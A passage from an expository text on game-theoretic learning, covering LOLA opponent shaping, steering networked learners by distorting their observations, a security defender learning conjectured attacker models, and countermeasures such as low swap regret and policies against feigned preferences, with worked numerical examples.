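Instead of planning a deception in advance, a program can take its opponent's learning into account each time it updates its own strategy. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this called LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters that define the two players' strategies, such as the weights of neural networks, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA learner tries to increase

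$$V_1(\theta_1,\,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

LOLA assumes that the opponent will take one step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the opponent's own payoff fastest, without anticipating LOLA's learning. The basic version also requires access to the opponent's parameters and payoffs.

In matching pennies, suppose the opponent shows heads 60% of the time and its step size $\eta$ is 0.25. Always showing heads would earn the matching player 0.20 now. But the opponent's next step would cut its own share of heads to 10%, and the same strategy would then lose 0.80. A player who maximises its payoff after that step shows heads only 55% of the time and earns 0.01. If the opponent never learns, this player earns 0.02 a round instead of the 0.20 it could have earned by always showing heads. If the opponent's step is four times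 as large as expected, the player loses 0.02.

Foerster and colleagues used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to test what happens when the assumption is false. Each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other −3. A "second-order" learner assumes that its opponent uses LOLA.

| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
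|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order and ordinary | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Second-order and LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

Being wrong about the opponent hurt only some of the learners. The second-order learner earned 0.18 less than LOLA against an ordinary learner. But two LOLA learners did best of all, usually by learning tit-for-tat, even though each wrongly assumed that the other was an ordinary learner. The ordinary learner also did better against LOLA than against a copy of itself, so steering can benefit the player being steered when the players share some interests.

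Not knowing the opponent's parameters reduced performance more. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins and each harms the other by taking the other's colour, LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from taking coins indiscriminately. Foerster and colleagues didn't test LOLA against an opponent that searches widely for ways to exploit it, but they expected that such ways might exist.

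### Distorting what learners observe

Someone outside the game can steer learners by altering their data. In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games*, Zhu and Han (2026) study agents in a network who affect one another but see only a noisy reading of their neighbours' combined effect. A designer adds a chosen amount to each reading. The agents fit their simplified models to the altered data and settle at a different Berk-Nash equilibrium.

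For example, suppose two workshops share a power line. A workshop that runs at level $x$ while the other runs at level $z$ earns $x(1-z/2)-x^2/2$. Each sees a reading of the disturbance $z/2$, treats it as constant background noise, and runs at 1 minus the reading.

| Added to each reading | Level of each workshop | Reading | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| +0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
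| −0.25 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.139 |

Without distortion, the workshops reach the Nash equilibrium despite their false assumption. Raising the readings makes both cut back to the level that maximises their joint payoff, while lowering the readings leaves both worse off. In every row, the readings match what the workshops expect.

The general formula for the equilibrium shows why this works:

$$(R+\tilde G)\,x=b-\delta.$$

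Here $x$ is the list of actions, $R$ contains the agents' private costs, $\tilde G$ is the network as they perceive it, $b$ is their private benefit from acting and $\delta$ is the distortion. Adding to an agent's reading has the same effect as taxing its activity, except that the agent doesn't know about the tax. Zhu and Han derive the distortion that minimises the agents' total cost within a fixed budget, but the designer needs to know the real network to calculate it.

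To measure the harm done by wrong models, they define a *value of misspecification*, the relative change in total cost between the Nash and Berk-Nash equilibria. They prove that its size is at most proportional to the gap between the real and perceived networks. They interpret a positive value as an increase in cost, but the total cost at the Nash equilibrium is negative in their model, so dividing by it reverses the sign.

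Zhu and Han's numerical case has 12 agents, each of whom pays attention to about three neighbours and so captures about 30% of the total influence. The best distortions ranged from −0.16 to 0.86, with the largest applied to an agent whose resulting action was 2.88. Total cost was lower than without distortion, but Zhu and Han don't report by how much, or how much the misspecification had raised it, so the case illustrates the method without showing that the effect is large.

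Agents could sometimes detect the distortion by checking their payoffs as well as their readings. In the second row of the workshop example, each agent expects to earn 0.125 but earns 0.25.

### Learning a wrong model of an attacker

The NotPetya malware of 2017 was designed to destroy data, but security researchers at first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) use this case to motivate a defence program that learns without assuming that any of its candidate models is correct.

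In Hammar and colleagues' game, an attacker takes over servers one at a time. The defender sees only security alerts, which ordinary users also trigger, and decides when to interrupt service to restore the servers. The program updates the probabilities of its candidate models by Bayes' rule, draws one at random, and plans a few steps ahead as if it were true. Hammar and colleagues prove that the program's beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting candidates if the network doesn't change. They also prove that if play settles, it settles at a version of Berk-Nash equilibrium.

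In simulations where the defender had only two possibilities to consider, after five rounds it correctly identified how many steps ahead the attacker planned. The further off its estimate was, the more it lost to the attacks. In another test, every attempted takeover succeeded, but none of the defender's candidate models put the success rate above 80%. Its beliefs still settled on the best-fitting candidates, as the theory predicts.

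Considering more candidates for the attacker's planning depth reduces the risk of leaving out the true one, but it takes longer. The program converged in 6.7 minutes with two candidates and in 137 minutes with eight. Fictitious play needed about 4,800 minutes to come close to converging, though it was solving a different problem, that of finding a Nash equilibrium.

Hammar and colleagues also tested the program on a virtual copy of a 64-server network, comparing it with two settings of SNORT, a widely used intrusion-prevention system. The stricter setting blocked a lot of attack traffic but also more legitimate traffic, and the looser setting blocked less of both. The learning program came close to whichever setting did better on each measure, and it adapted when the pattern of alerts changed partway through.

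This test is weak evidence of safety against a capable attacker. The defender had only two candidate models, which exactly matched the true patterns before and after the change, so its model was not misspecified. The attacker attacked at every step and never tried to influence what the defender learned. A real attacker could set off false alarms until the defender began to ignore alarms, which would be adversarial Goodhart.

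### Countermeasures and their costs

A learner can protect itself against steering by keeping its *swap regret* low as well as its ordinary regret. Swap regret measures, for each action, how much more the learner would have earned by playing another action in the rounds when it chose that one. In Deng and colleagues' game, a learner with low swap regret would switch from Right to Middle, because Middle would have earned more in the rounds when it chose Right. The rival would then start losing 2 a round. Deng and colleagues prove that no rival can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. Assos and colleagues cite a 2022 result showing that no other kind of algorithm provides this protection.

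A learner with low swap regret may still do badly, because the Stackelberg outcome can be much better for the rival than for the learner. It may also be easier to steer to that outcome than a mean-based learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a family of games in which a rival who must discover its best commitment can do so fairly quickly against a learner with low swap regret. Against a mean-based learner, the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions.

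Feigned preferences need a different remedy, because a consistent liar can't be told apart from an honest player with other preferences. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender announce in advance how it will respond to whatever preferences it learns. For instance, it could always guard B one percentage point less than seems optimal. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally would then have to attack B and get 0.51, less than the 0.75 it gets by being honest. But the same rule would lead an honest attacker to choose B, and the defender would then lose 0.76 instead of 0.25, so a small adjustment that defeats one lie can do more harm than the lie itself.

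Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best overall policy, under which no attacker gains by lying. The method requires a complete list of possible attackers, and finding the best policy is NP-hard in Stackelberg games generally. In their simulations with randomly generated attackers, a defender who ignored deception lost little. The defender lost much more when the list always included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other attackers could then imitate that one. The best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of this loss.

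They also propose a simpler rule that needs no list. When the supposed attacker would be indifferent between targets, the defender randomly chooses which one to tip it towards. In the two-target example, this reduces the liar's average payoff from 1.50 to 1.00, still more than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

In a zero-sum game small enough to solve, the defender can instead limit the exploitability of whatever strategy it learns, as Li and Huang's certified program did in Leduc poker.
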